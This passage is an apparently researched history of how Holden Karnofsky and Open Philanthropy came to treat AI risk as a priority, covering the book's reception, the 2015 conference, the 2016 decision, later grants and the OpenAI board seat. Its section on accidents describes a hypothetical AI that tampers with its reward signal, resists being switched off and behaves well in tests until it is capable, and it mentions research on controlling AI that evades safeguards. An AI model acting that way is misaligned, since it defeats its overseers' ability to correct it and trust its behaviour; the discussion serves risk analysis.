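Karnofsky nevertheless said that his most dramatic change of view came from the book and the reaction to it. He had skimmed it before publication and thought its message very similar to MIRI's, though clearer and more careful. MIRI had made little headway with that message, so he expected AI researchers to ignore the book or pan it. Instead it attracted a lot of favourable attention, and friends told him that many of its points were new to their colleagues in AI and machine learning.

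What his friends told him is the best evidence here, because people can't have a good answer to an argument they haven't encountered. It was hearsay, but it counted against his 2012 theory more directly than praise from famous people did. MIRI's *Three misconceptions in Edge.org’s conversation on “The Myth of AI”* (2014) traces often-repeated warnings by Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking to the book, but neither was an AI researcher.

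Karnofsky also gave weight to Russell's agreement that there was a value alignment problem. Russell was the kind of expert whose support Karnofsky had found missing. But Russell's view was not new. He had told GiveWell in February how hard it would be to write an acceptable utility function, or to teach a machine one by rewarding good behaviour. His textbook had discussed the danger for years, as Muehlhauser had pointed out in 2012. Russell's agreement also could not show what the field as a whole thought.

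Utopia or Dystopia's *Is AI a Myth* (2014) describes several prominent sceptics that autumn, including the philosopher John Searle in *The New York Review of Books* and the technologist Jaron Lanier on the website Edge. Open Philanthropy's staff thought the Edge discussion broadly represented the case against worrying about AI, so it gives some idea of the arguments they rejected.

In *The Myth Of AI*, Lanier asks readers to imagine cheap, 3D-printed drones that fly around killing people. He argues that it makes no difference whether terrorists or an AI control them, because the drones are the problem, and that worrying about the AI distracts people from the political work of controlling such devices. No existing algorithm was good enough to run the drones anyway. He also compares the expectation of an all-powerful AI to religious ideas about a god and the end of days.

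Lanier had a good point about drones, but controlling one kind of device would give little protection against the system Bostrom worried about, which would be clever enough to find or invent its own means of doing harm. The abilities of algorithms in 2014 also had little bearing on a danger that might be decades away. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the August 2015 write-up of the shallow investigation, Open Philanthropy's staff agreed with Russell that many critics had missed the strongest arguments. Some, for example, attacked the idea of a conscious machine with hostile emotions, when Bostrom's concern was a machine that faithfully pursues a badly specified goal.

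The weakness of the published criticism is useful evidence only because people had begun to respond to the book. In 2012, Karnofsky could suppose that experts had a good rebuttal but no reason to write it down. Once the book was famous, they had a reason, and he did not find their responses compelling. Still, the online discussion was not a thorough search for the best counterargument, and the rigorous assessment Berger had wanted did not exist.

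### How far should the book have moved him?

Some illustrative numbers give a sense of the scale, though Karnofsky published none himself. Suppose he began 80% confident that experts had strong counterarguments, and that the book had a 10% chance of a warm reception if they did and a 50% chance if they did not. A warm reception would then be five times as likely without the counterarguments.

Out of 100 such cases, experts have counterarguments in 80, and the book does well in 8 of those. They have none in the other 20, and the book does well in 10 of those. Karnofsky has learned that he is in one of the 18 cases where the book does well, so the chance that experts have counterarguments is 8 ÷ 18, or about 44%. The same sum in odds is

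4:1 × 1:5 = 4:5.

One surprise could therefore take him from fairly confident to slightly doubtful, even if his initial confidence was reasonable. But if a warm reception were only twice as likely if the counterarguments didn't exist as if they did, he should still have been 67% confident that they existed.

The 44% also doesn't measure the chance that AI is safe. Experts might have no answer to a bad argument because they have never looked at it. Once Karnofsky could no longer object that "the experts must know better", he had to judge the argument for himself.

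### Puerto Rico

GiveWell paused its investigation when it learned that the Future of Life Institute, a new volunteer-run group concerned with existential risks, was planning a conference on the subject. The conference took place in San Juan from 2 to 5 January 2015. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), the organising committee included Russell, Peter Norvig of Google and the three founders of DeepMind. One session was about whether an "intelligence explosion" was science or fiction and whether Friendly AI was possible. Bostrom and Musk spoke, and Yudkowsky sat on the panel with Shane Legg of DeepMind. Some of the most prominent people in AI were now discussing MIRI's questions with one of its founders.

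Karnofsky did not attend. Steinhardt and Howie Lempel, who worked on catastrophic risks for Open Philanthropy, went on its behalf, and Karnofsky relied on their reports. The organisers barred the press and kept all statements private unless the speaker agreed to share them, so outsiders cannot check what persuaded him.

The guests were also not a random sample of AI researchers. Jaan Tallinn, who had argued with Karnofsky about tool AI in 2011, helped pay for the event, and several MIRI staff came. But not all the guests were believers, as Mitchell and Dietterich also took part.

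After the conference, many researchers signed an open letter calling for more research to make AI systems "robust and beneficial". In March 2015 Open Philanthropy called the conference "a major update" and thought the letter made fairly clear that a wide variety of experts saw real risks in AI and believed people could already do useful work on them.

Someone could sign the letter because they worried about self-driving cars or unemployment and still think Bostrom's scenario absurd. Karnofsky acknowledged in 2016 that the letter did not clearly endorse the arguments in *Superintelligence*. He believed only that the letter and the conference reports had refuted his guess about hidden counterarguments.

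In August 2015, Open Philanthropy reasoned that if the signatories did mean to support research on losing control of AI, that was a reason to take the problem more seriously. If they did not, their signing without any public disclaimer suggested that they had not engaged with the question, which was also a reason to err on the side of concern. Normally, an observation can't support a conclusion if every alternative would have supported it too. The reasoning works only because leading researchers could have refused to sign, or explained in public why the fear of losing control was mistaken. That would have counted against working on the problem, and as far as Open Philanthropy could find, it had not happened.

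The conference should also have moved Karnofsky less than the book, since much of the evidence overlapped. In the illustrative calculation, a second, fully independent surprise of the same strength would reduce the chance of strong counterarguments from 44% to about 14%. But Bostrom, Russell and Musk were prominent in both the conference and the debate over the book. If the conference's outcome was only twice as likely without strong counterarguments as with them, the chance that they exist falls only to 29%.

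### Musk's money and the research grants

Musk then gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for research. Open Philanthropy looked for neglected causes, so Karnofsky wondered whether the events that had convinced him had convinced other donors too. In March 2015 Open Philanthropy made biosecurity its top priority and put AI in the next group, with geoengineering and solar storms. Staff thought AI might be the only risk on their list more threatening than biosecurity, but they ranked it lower because they were unsure what Musk's money would leave for anyone else to fund.

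They found out by following the institute's grant competition. It drew about 300 applications asking for nearly $100 million, but only about $6 million was available. Lempel reviewed the first round with Dario Amodei's help and found promising proposals that the institute would have to reject. Open Philanthropy contributed $1,186,000, and the institute funded 37 projects, according to GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015). Three of them aimed to teach AI systems what people want by observing their behaviour. Others dealt with explaining a machine's decisions, the economic effects of AI, and human control over weapons.

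The competition showed that Musk had not solved the funding problem. It also showed that academics would work on AI safety if somebody paid them, as Dietterich had predicted in his interview. Dietterich doubted that AI would improve itself explosively, but he won a grant himself for research that Open Philanthropy valued, on systems that detect when something is abnormal.

The 300 applications did not necessarily come from scientists worried about AI risk, because the topics were broad and researchers also apply for grants because they need money. Open Philanthropy had reservations about the response too. It saw far fewer very strong proposals than the institute's first estimate had implied. Some good ones from leading institutions dropped out between rounds, possibly because the grants were small for the effort involved. Deep learning, the fastest-moving part of AI, was under-represented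 among the winners.

Open Philanthropy next hired Daniel Dewey as a contractor to survey the whole field. Dewey came from Bostrom's institute at Oxford and had helped run the grant competition, so he was well placed to find out who was working on what and where there were gaps. By then Karnofsky had already accepted that the danger was real, but he needed to know whether there was anything left for a new donor to do. He wrote that the competition and the survey both made the cause more attractive to him, as did a change in his view of how soon transformative AI might arrive.

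### The other causes he listed

Karnofsky considered his change of mind about experts the most important factor, but he named several others.

One reason was technical. In 2012 Karnofsky knew that agents might be easier to build than tools, and that people might be unable to see how an AI reached its answers, but he thought both unlikely. Deep learning and reinforcement learning made him take both possibilities more seriously. A program rewarded for high scores in a video game becomes good at choosing the next button to press. To use it as an agent, programmers only have to let it press the buttons. To make it a tool in Karnofsky's sense, they would have to extract a readable plan, with its likely effects, from a network trained only to play.

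This weakened Objection 2 on its merits, regardless of what experts thought of it. Karnofsky did not drop the objection entirely. He wrote in 2016 that he saw a greater risk that the tool approach would be unworkable, and the August 2015 write-up still referred readers to his 2012 post for the possibility that powerful tools might come before agents.

His opinion of the effective altruism community also rose. He had once thought its members reached strange conclusions from simple logic without investigating them. After getting to know more of them, he decided some had studied their subjects in great depth, and he was especially impressed by Carl Shulman. Open Philanthropy's research kept leading it to causes the community already liked, such as farm animal welfare and biosecurity. He said a changing social circle played a relatively minor part in his change of mind.

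Karnofsky had previously tried to model himself on people with obvious achievements, but he found that such people were often too busy to think carefully about unusual topics, or had habits of thought shaped by their own work. A brilliant machine learning researcher, for example, might never have had time to consider where the technology was heading.

This reasoning risks counting the same evidence twice. Karnofsky trusted the community more partly because it had noticed AI risk early, and he took AI risk more seriously partly because he trusted the community. He acknowledged that his changes of mind had driven one another. The causes that he and the community had independently agreed on are better evidence of its judgement, because they do not depend on it being right about AI.

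Most generally, Karnofsky lost some of his faith in feedback loops. GiveWell's study of 100 claimed successes in philanthropy surprised him because many foundations had achieved roughly what they set out to do with little feedback. Research institutions such as Bell Labs, Xerox PARC and DARPA had produced great value with hardly any competition or accountability. He was also struck by how often thinkers had reasoned their way to correct conclusions from few facts. Jeremy Bentham, for example, used simple logic to argue for equal rights for women and the decriminalisation of homosexuality long before most people agreed.

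Survivorship bias is an obvious worry, since people remember the thinkers who were right. Karnofsky tried to allow for this by looking for famous scientists who had been badly wrong outside their own fields, and he found fewer than he expected. But he was still starting with famous people, and he admitted that he had not kept good records. The foundations are better evidence because he looked at the few largest ones rather than picking winners from thousands.

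This made him more willing to fund speculative work, but it does not answer Objection 1. A foundation that misjudges a grant loses some money, whereas Karnofsky had been talking about a machine that people could launch only once. The lack of feedback, which had been a reason to doubt the institute's remedy, became part of the case for preparing early. Open Philanthropy's 2015 write-up gave the difficulty of managing fast-changing AI by trial and error as a reason to worry about the technology.

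Finally, MIRI had become better run and more focused. This improved Karnofsky's opinion of the organisation, but it had little bearing on whether AI was dangerous.

### A subject without experts

By early 2015 Karnofsky believed that value alignment was a real risk and that he had misread the experts' silence. He concluded that expertise on the dangers of advanced AI did not belong to any established field, academic or otherwise. The subject mixed technical and social questions, was not confined to one branch of computer science, and was not directly connected to a recognised current problem. He knew of nobody who was clearly an expert on it, or who had clearly thought about it more than Bostrom and some MIRI staff.

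He changed his habits accordingly. He would spend more time investigating ideas that seemed important but strange. He would be less inclined to treat a lack of expert endorsements as proof that such an idea was wrong, and would need less evidence to conclude that experts had simply not engaged with it. He would also pay more attention to ideas that had become popular among effective altruists.

The new view fits what GiveWell heard in 2014 better than the old one. Mitchell, Russell and Dietterich disagreed about the danger, but all three said it had received little serious study. The new view also made Karnofsky's job harder. In 2012 he had hoped that the right experts could tell him whether the institute was wrong. Now the people who had thought most about the question had mostly taken it up because they were worried, and no independent profession existed to check their work.

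## What did Open Philanthropy decide in 2016, and on what argument?

Karnofsky had no established experts to defer to, so he had to make the case for working on AI himself, with help from a few advisers. In two posts in May 2016, he first explained what kind of AI concerned Open Philanthropy and how soon it might arrive, then announced and defended the decision. He wrote both posts under his own name, and described the views in the second as fairly but not perfectly representative of those of the other staff working on AI.

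### The decision

Open Philanthropy made the risks from advanced AI a major priority for 2016 and placed a larger bet on them than on any other focus area, mostly in senior staff time, which was scarcer than money. Karnofsky did not know whether he would find any very large grants to make that year, and warned that it could be a long time before the programme gave away large sums. He promised a formal review in about a year.

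The decision committed Open Philanthropy to working on AI risk, but not to funding any particular organisation. Karnofsky planned to look for four main kinds of grant: support for groups already working on the risks, technical research, analysis of strategy and policy, and fellowships or similar programmes to bring more people into the field. He normally preferred causes that had plenty of grants ready to make and needed little staff time. AI risk met neither condition, but he thought the case for it was strong enough to choose it anyway.

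### What counts as transformative AI

Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, began by asking which developments in history had mattered most and whether anything in AI could compare. He thought of the agricultural and industrial revolutions, and defined transformative AI roughly as AI that brings about a transition at least as significant as either. Since that leaves a lot to judgement, he added a more detailed definition. AI would probably qualify if any of these became true:

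- AI systems can do everything human scientists do, without human help, in developing a technology that goes on to drive such a transition.
- AI systems can do the work that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or earned more than half of its wages, unaided and for about what it would cost to employ people.
- A technology that is itself a form of AI, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, becomes advanced enough to drive such a transition.

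This definition is based on AI's effects on the world, so a system could meet it while lacking many human abilities. A program that greatly sped up one important science might qualify, even if it could do nothing else. The 2012 debate had been about a machine that outperformed humans at everything that mattered.

The broader definition makes the forecast easier to defend because more outcomes would fulfill it. But it also makes the forecast less informative about the danger the institute had in mind, since a major advance in surveillance, for example, could transform the world without any machine pursuing goals of its own.

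### How likely was it within 20 years?

Karnofsky first looked at what experts predicted and what trends implied. He relied on a review by Muehlhauser, the institute's former executive director, who was by then doing research for Open Philanthropy.

Muehlhauser found only one survey without serious problems in its choice of experts. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom had approached the 100 most-cited living AI scientists and asked when there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of a machine that could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. The median answers were 2024, 2050 and 2070, and the means were 2034, 2072 and 2168. Both 10% dates fell within 20 years of 2016.

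Karnofsky gave this little weight because he thought the scientists had answered off the cuff. Muehlhauser had noticed another reason for suspicion in a larger collection of forecasts, where the median prediction had moved back by about a year with every year that passed, always staying between 10 and 50 years away. People who have no idea when a technology will arrive may pick dates in that range because a sooner date seems rash and a later one overconfident.

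The trends were even less helpful. Forecasters usually estimated how much computing the human brain does and worked out when a computer could do as much at a reasonable price. One method implied that this much computing power already cost about $3 an hour, while others gave dates as late as 2087. Estimates of the brain's computing power differed by many orders of magnitude, and hardware was only part of the problem. Computers had probably had as much computing power as a honeybee's brain for some time, but nobody could build a tiny robot that looked after itself in the wild.

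#### Recent progress and open problems

Karnofsky gave more weight to what AI researchers had recently achieved and what they still had to do. The error rate of the best programs in a leading image recognition contest fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.6% in 2015, below a trained human's 5.1%. The error rate on a standard speech recognition test fell from about 24% to about 8% in four years. In March 2016, AlphaGo won four of five games against Lee Sedol, one of the world's top Go players.

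All these advances used deep learning, which trains large neural networks on data. Many of the people Karnofsky spoke to assumed that each human ability would need its own specialised breakthrough, in which case progress would be slow. Others thought a few general methods might work for almost everything. He considered both possible, but saw deep learning as evidence for the second view. He thought there was a real possibility that deep learning, perhaps with one to three more equally general breakthroughs, would be enough for transformative AI.

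To test this idea, his technical advisers Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt spent several months listing the "core open problems" in AI, meaning kinds of human reasoning that researchers had not yet reproduced. Three other early-career researchers joined them. Karnofsky got the impression that it was not clear the list was very long, that many of the problems might share solutions, and that none was certain to require decades of trial and error. Taken together, the group's opinions suggested at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years.

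#### Past false alarms

AI researchers had made badly wrong forecasts before. Muehlhauser reviewed the original forecasts and concluded that the hype had peaked between 1956 and 1973. After that, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect, and the excitement of the early 1980s was about programs for narrow commercial jobs. Karnofsky admitted that he might well have believed the early forecasts at the time, but he didn't think this history was strong evidence against his own forecast.

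He was right not to treat it as decisive. One period of false hope is a small sample, and a 10% estimate would be well calibrated if nine out of ten such alarms turned out to be false.

#### The estimate and what would have lowered it

Karnofsky concluded there was at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years. He called this view moderately robust, meaning he was fairly confident the most thorough possible investigation would also put the chance at 10% or higher. He was highly confident it would put the chance at 1% or higher. Without this view, he wrote, AI would probably still have been a focus area, but a lower priority.

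He argued that this was different from a Pascal's mugging. The fact that nobody can prove a probability is tiny does not make it reasonably large, and he said he would have given a lower figure if the investigation had turned out differently. In particular, he would have done so if:

- the list of core open problems had looked longer and more varied;
- the advisers had given lower odds;
- surveys of experts had put the 10% date much further away;
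- trends had shown that computers were still several decades from matching the brain's processing power.

He also compared the estimate with other forecasts. Leaving aside advances caused mainly by AI, he gave no more than a 5% chance that meat grown from stem cells would compete with ordinary meat within 20 years, or that a highly effective drug against many kinds of cancer would reach the market. So he was not giving 10% to everything he couldn't rule out.

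But readers could not check the most important evidence. Karnofsky did not publish the list of open problems or the conversations, and he said it would not be realistic to try to convince outsiders in the post. To reach his view of the open problems, they would have to become technical experts or get to know some closely. His three main advisers were friends he had met through GiveWell and effective altruism. According to Open Philanthropy's notes on the post, Amodei and Olah worked at Google Brain, one of Google's AI labs, and Steinhardt was a doctoral student at Stanford. They were well placed to know the latest research, but Karnofsky acknowledged that they were not a representative sample.

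Muehlhauser's experience is another reason for caution. He had sometimes persuaded people to change their minds about one part of an AI forecast, such as how much to learn from past failures, but their overall estimates rarely moved. He wondered whether people's estimates, including his own, had ever been based on the reasons they gave. His 70% range for human-level AI was 10 to 120 years, which is too wide to give much support to any particular figure.

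### Was the cause important?

Open Philanthropy judged causes by importance, neglectedness and tractability. For importance, Karnofsky described three groups of risks.

The first was *misuse*. Transformative AI could help create enormously powerful technologies, and an authoritarian government or a terrorist group might get hold of them. He thought the damage could be nearly limitless and perhaps permanent.

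The second was *accidents*, in which an AI system pursues a goal its designers did not intend or fails to notice that its surroundings have changed. Karnofsky gave the example of a program trained to win video games, which learns to maximize its reward signal. A much more capable system with access to the real world might discover how to tamper with the signal itself, and then avoid being switched off so that nobody could undo the change. This would correctly solve the problem its designers had set. The system might behave well in every test, because it would not discover this solution until it was clever enough and knew enough about the world.

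The third group of risks came from *widespread use* of AI that worked as intended. Automation could cost people their jobs and increase inequality, for example. Open Philanthropy was less likely to work on these risks because it expected them to develop gradually, do less extreme damage and attract more attention from others.

Karnofsky expected AI to be good for the world on balance. He thought that only some kinds of transformative AI could cause a catastrophic accident, and that one was fairly unlikely because people would take precautions. But companies or governments racing to deploy powerful systems might be careless, and bad behaviour could be hard to distinguish from behaviour that was merely clever and unexpected.

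Karnofsky argued that the stakes were far higher than in any US policy issue Open Philanthropy had looked at, high enough to make up for a 90% chance that the work would not matter within 20 years. That 90% covers only timing. A donor also needs to know how likely transformative AI is to cause a catastrophe and how likely early work is to prevent it. If those chances were 5% and 1%, the overall chance of preventing a catastrophe would be 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.01, or one in 20,000. The work could still be an excellent bet at those odds, but Karnofsky spent most of his effort estimating the chance that transformative AI would arrive within 20 years and published no figures for the other two.

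### Was it neglected?

Few of the many people working on AI were working on its risks. Karnofsky found only a few organisations focused on the problem, most of them connected to effective altruism, and hardly any of their staff had substantial experience in mainstream AI research. Academic researchers had little professional incentive to study the risks. He also wanted more institutions, including ones with strong policy expertise, to work out how governments and companies should respond to the different ways transformative AI might develop.

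Elon Musk had been the largest private funder, but he was now concentrating on OpenAI, then a non-profit AI company whose backers had committed $1 billion. This left room for another donor, but it also weakened the case for one, because Karnofsky admitted that well-funded labs might end up doing all the useful work themselves. In September 2016 *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, a report in the philanthropy press, described Open Philanthropy as the latest funder to make the subject a chief concern. But a year after the announcement, Dewey (2017) reported in *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* that few other funders had moved in.

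### Could anyone do useful work so early?

Karnofsky's biggest doubt had long been whether work on AI risk was tractable. Transformative AI might be more than 100 years away, and he had put a lot of weight on the argument that the technology would by then be so different that earlier technical work would be useless. In his Objection 3 of 2012, he had similarly expected Friendliness theory to be irrelevant by the time anyone could use it.

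He gave two reasons for changing his mind. One was the estimated 10% chance that transformative AI would arrive within 20 years, because work done in 2016 was much more likely to be relevant if it did. If early research had a 50% chance of being relevant in that case and a 5% chance otherwise, the first scenario would contribute 0.1 × 0.5, or 5 percentage points, to the overall chance of relevance. The second would contribute 0.9 × 0.05, or 4.5 points. More than half the expected benefit would then come from a scenario that was only 10% likely.

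The other reason was that he had heard about specific problems researchers could start on straight away, such as teaching AI systems what people value, preventing them from tampering with their own rewards, and getting them to notice unfamiliar situations. In June he added a link to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper his three advisers had written with others. Researchers could study such problems in existing AI systems, so this work was easier to test than a theory of Friendliness for a machine nobody could build.

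Karnofsky also hoped that funding this research would create a larger community of experts, who would be useful later even if their early results were not. Dewey, who ran the programme, made building this community the core of its strategy. He thought the world would have much better prospects if many people had spent years thinking about transformative AI and criticising each other's work before it arrived than if it surprised everyone. Since nobody could run experiments on the long-term future, he proposed measuring the growth of the field instead.

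This gave Open Philanthropy some of the feedback that Karnofsky had wanted from the institute, but only about an intermediate goal, since a field can grow quickly without making AI any safer. Dewey acknowledged that growing the field might be the wrong strategy, though he thought the worst outcome would be a community of experts on a problem that turned out to be easy.

### How funding could do harm

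Karnofsky warned that donors could easily make things worse. Publicity about the risks could lead to alarmist news stories and then to hasty regulation. He thought regulating AI in 2016 would probably be unhelpful, because existing systems did a lot of good and posed few risks. AI researchers who opposed regulation might then refuse to discuss the risks. Promoting research that leading scientists did not respect could also discredit the subject.

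He wanted to fund careful analysis of whether and when governments should intervene, even if the analysis produced only arguments against regulation for the foreseeable future. But he worried that people paid to study misuse would have an incentive to draw as much attention to it as possible.

In 2012 Karnofsky had accused the institute of making a catastrophe more likely by encouraging people to build dangerous machines. In 2016 he neither listed nor discussed the danger that a donor who funded AI researchers and worked closely with AI labs might also speed up the technology it was worried about. He treated slower progress mainly as a cost of bad regulation. This followed from his view that AI would probably be good for the world, but readers more worried about accidents would have wanted him to address the danger.

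### Why this funder?

Karnofsky thought Open Philanthropy was unusually well placed to avoid these mistakes because it knew the effective altruists who had worked on AI risk the longest and could reach leading AI researchers through Dewey and the technical advisers. Dewey also had ties to the first group, as a former research associate at MIRI. Karnofsky wanted technical experts to have a large role in judging research, and said Open Philanthropy would not have joined the 2015 grant competition if non-technical staff had been choosing the winners.

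Karnofsky noted that the same contacts could also mislead Open Philanthropy by creating an "echo chamber", in which close advisers and effective altruists reinforced one another's belief that AI mattered. To guard against this, Open Philanthropy asked 35 AI researchers it did not know well for their opinions, making a particular effort to find critics. By the time of the announcement it had spoken to 25 of them, about three-quarters of whom were senior researchers and the rest students or junior researchers.

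Open Philanthropy met fewer strong sceptics than it expected, and most of the researchers it spoke to seemed broadly supportive. This made Karnofsky slightly more confident. A slight change was about right, because most of the researchers had not spent much time on the question, and a few prominent people he suspected of being very sceptical had declined to talk. The conversations were also confidential, so outsiders could not judge how good the objections were.

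### How the argument compares with the institute's

In 2016, Open Philanthropy shared the institute's concern about AI, but its argument depended on much less of the institute's case being true. The table compares that argument with the six steps Karnofsky had attributed to the institute in 2012.

| The institute's argument | Karnofsky's position in 2016 | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AGI may arrive within 20 to 100 years | At least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years | Kept, with a broader definition and a number |
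| 2. It will probably maximise a utility function | Some advanced systems will pursue goals, but others could transform the world without doing so | Weakened |
| 3. It will be too powerful for humans to stop | One or more unchecked systems could do enormous damage | Weakened |
| 4. Its goals will decide whether it improves the world or wipes out humanity | Badly specified goals are one of several dangers, and AI will probably do more good than harm | Weakened |
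| 5. Its goals will be Unfriendly unless designers take great care | Goals could go wrong in ways that tests miss, but people will probably take precautions | Weakened |
| 6. Researchers must therefore develop a theory of Friendliness | Researchers should work on a range of technical and policy problems, and more people should join them | Dropped |

Each step of the institute's argument depended on the ones before it, so a reader who rejected the second had no reason to accept the sixth. The 2016 argument could still hold if one of its steps was wrong. If every powerful AI turned out to be a tool, accidents of the kind Karnofsky described would be much less likely, but people could still misuse the tools, as he had warned Tallinn in 2011. The argument also didn't depend on a sudden jump to superhuman AI, which Karnofsky had considered very unlikely in 2012, although rapid progress would make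 the risks harder to manage.

Karnofsky had moved closer to the institute's view on accidents. In 2012 he had suggested that ordinary engineering might make AI friendly, since programmers would keep only what worked well. The program that tampers with its reward is an example of how that could fail. It closely resembles Yudkowsky's AI whose goal is to produce smiles, since both pass their tests while they are weak.

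Karnofsky's view of what to do about the risk had changed much less. The Singularity Institute had wanted a theory that would make the first AGI safe, while he now wanted many researchers to try different approaches, mostly on existing kinds of AI. He also did not claim that MIRI, which Open Philanthropy assessed separately that year, was the best group to do the work.

### Objections from both sides

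Andrew Ng, a leading AI researcher, was the best-known sceptic Karnofsky quoted. Ng had compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. He thought AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years, if ever, and did not see how to work on the problem productively. Karnofsky accepted that Ng could be right about some kinds of AI but had found no systematic argument for this view. This was a fair answer on timing, since Karnofsky needed only a 10% chance and other experts disagreed with Ng. Ng's doubt that anyone could work on the problem productively was harder to dismiss, and Karnofsky listed it among his own reservations. Karnofsky also thought his view of accidents could change significantly within a year or so.

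AI risk remained a priority for Open Philanthropy in 2017. In a talk that year, Dewey said that the 10% estimate still looked plausible and that the problem seemed more tractable than before, because it had been easier than he expected to interest AI researchers in it. He now gave the deadline as 2036 instead of "20 years" so that it would not move back each year.

Yudkowsky later argued that the estimate was far too relaxed. In December 2025 he started an online discussion, *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, in which he compared concessions like "10% by 2036" to an announcement on a sinking ship. Just as a few passengers begin to listen to warnings, a man in an expensive suit says that his expert analysis gives a 10% chance of the ship sinking as early as next week. Yudkowsky thought such statements did harm because they came from people with more prestige than those raising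 the alarm.

Others replied that Open Philanthropy had made AI such a high priority because of the 10%, at a time when most people thought AGI was far away. They added that Open Philanthropy had deliberately looked for work that would help if AI came soon. The person who oversaw its AI work from 2016 to 2022 wrote that a chance of 10% to 50% by 2036 had felt high enough to justify urgent action. By the time of the discussion, that person put the chance at over 50% by about 2031.

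The replies are convincing about the decision itself, because a higher estimate would have supported the same priority. Yudkowsky had a better point about how the number sounded in public. Karnofsky had written "at least 10%", but people often repeat a minimum as if it were a best guess, and a 10% chance in 20 years does not sound like an emergency.

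## What has the 2016 decision led to?

Karnofsky warned in 2016 that it could be a long time before the AI programme gave away large sums. He was right, apart from one very large grant in 2017. An old version of Open Philanthropy's page for the programme lists more than 240 grants worth over $370 million. The organisation, now called Coefficient Giving, committed $352 million in August 2026 alone.

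### How much money, and who received it

The recent totals come from Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), and the figures for technical research come from its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026).

| Year | Technical safety, security and field-building | Technical safety team only |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $168 million | $46 million |
| 2025 | $351 million | $157 million |
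| 2026 | Over $1 billion expected | Not published |

Figures for earlier years come from outside counts, which are probably too low. Longterm Wiki's page *Coefficient Giving* lists about $46 million in AI safety funding for 2023. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* counts $63.6 million for 2024, well under half of what the funder reported.

The funder's share of the field's philanthropic money is also uncertain. The same 2024 tally put the whole field at $111.2 million, which would make Open Philanthropy's share 57%. For 2025, Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists $409 million from Coefficient Giving, about 72% of the table's total, though the table counts some money twice. But Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) puts climate philanthropy at $9–15 billion in 2023, about 20 times what AI safety received in 2024. That implies AI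 safety received $450–750 million, of which the $168 million would be only 22–37%. The estimates differ mainly because people define the field differently. Manifund still considers Coefficient Giving the biggest funder by far. Its share may be falling, since the 2026 forecasts in Manifund's table would put it at about 54%.

According to Coefficient Giving's *AI Program Update* (2025), the grants fall into three main groups: technical research, governance and policy, and building up the field. The technical recipients include Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control even if they try to evade their safeguards. Policy grants have gone to think tanks such as RAND and to a centre at Georgetown University that tracks AI investment and computer chips.

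The third group best fits Dewey's plan to create a community of experts before anyone urgently needed one. In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 to people at Stanford who wanted to run a summer programme for software engineers interested in AI safety. Its first cohort had five fellows. The programme, now called MATS, trains several cohorts a year, each of around 100 people, and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security.

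Grants have also become larger and faster. Dewey spent about 100 hours studying MIRI's research before a $500,000 grant in 2016. In 2026 Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety, 12 days after first speaking with the founder. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research. Moving quickly makes sense for a funder that thinks it may have only a few years left, but it leaves less time to find out whether a project is good.

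### A seat on OpenAI's board

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended its big early grant, $30 million over three years to OpenAI. This was 60 times as much as its first grant to MIRI. OpenAI was then a non-profit, and most of its work went into making AI more capable. It had asked about money for safety research, but Open Philanthropy proposed general funding instead, along with a board seat for Karnofsky, who would oversee safety and governance with one other director.

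Open Philanthropy (2017) expected to achieve more through this partnership than through the money. It reasoned that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over events than any group that worked only on the risks. It knew of only two organisations, OpenAI and DeepMind, that clearly combined leading research, top researchers and an explicit aim of building transformative AI. A close relationship with one of them would help it understand the field and might make safety research more respectable. It also found planning ten or more years ahead very hard, so it valued being in a position to react.

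Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and argue for alignment research, serious analysis of future policy problems, and high-quality basic research. Basic research is a strange aim for a donor worried about AI, because it can also make the company's systems more powerful. The published case for the grant did not discuss that danger, and neither had Karnofsky in 2016.

Critics soon objected that a donor who feared AI should not be paying to build it, and that a richer OpenAI would speed up the race with DeepMind. In a later online discussion, one critic compared AI research to drawing balls from an urn at $1 million each, where each ball has a 1% chance of being a breakthrough. At those odds, spending $30 million gives a 26% chance of at least one breakthrough.

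That calculation assumes OpenAI could not have found the money elsewhere. A defender of the grant, who had reviewed messages from the time and spoken to Karnofsky, thought it could have. OpenAI's first backers had pledged up to $1 billion. The defender thought that without the grant, OpenAI would most likely have run short of money sooner and brought forward its 2019 fundraising and its for-profit arm. The critic conceded that $30 million would make little difference to an organisation with access to much more. The defender's argument is stronger, though it can't be tested.

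It is harder to tell what the board seat achieved. Open Philanthropy had said it would ask whether the partnership had led to concrete changes at OpenAI, but people with inside knowledge say confidentiality prevents them from giving details. The defender said only that Karnofsky had encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on safety and governance. In 2023 Karnofsky told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the seat was meant to help with governance at a crucial early stage. He acknowledged that some people believed OpenAI had been bad for the world.

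Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021, citing a potential conflict of interest because his wife had co-founded Anthropic, a rival. Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the board that year. In November 2023 she and three other directors dismissed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Most of the staff threatened to leave, Altman returned within days, and Toner lost her seat.

Open Philanthropy was therefore right that OpenAI would become extremely important, which few people would have bet $30 million on in 2017. Its plan to use that insight by taking a board seat was much less successful. The seat gave it influence while OpenAI was a small non-profit, but when the directors used their greatest power and fired the chief executive, pressure from staff and investors led to his reinstatement.

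### Karnofsky moves to Anthropic

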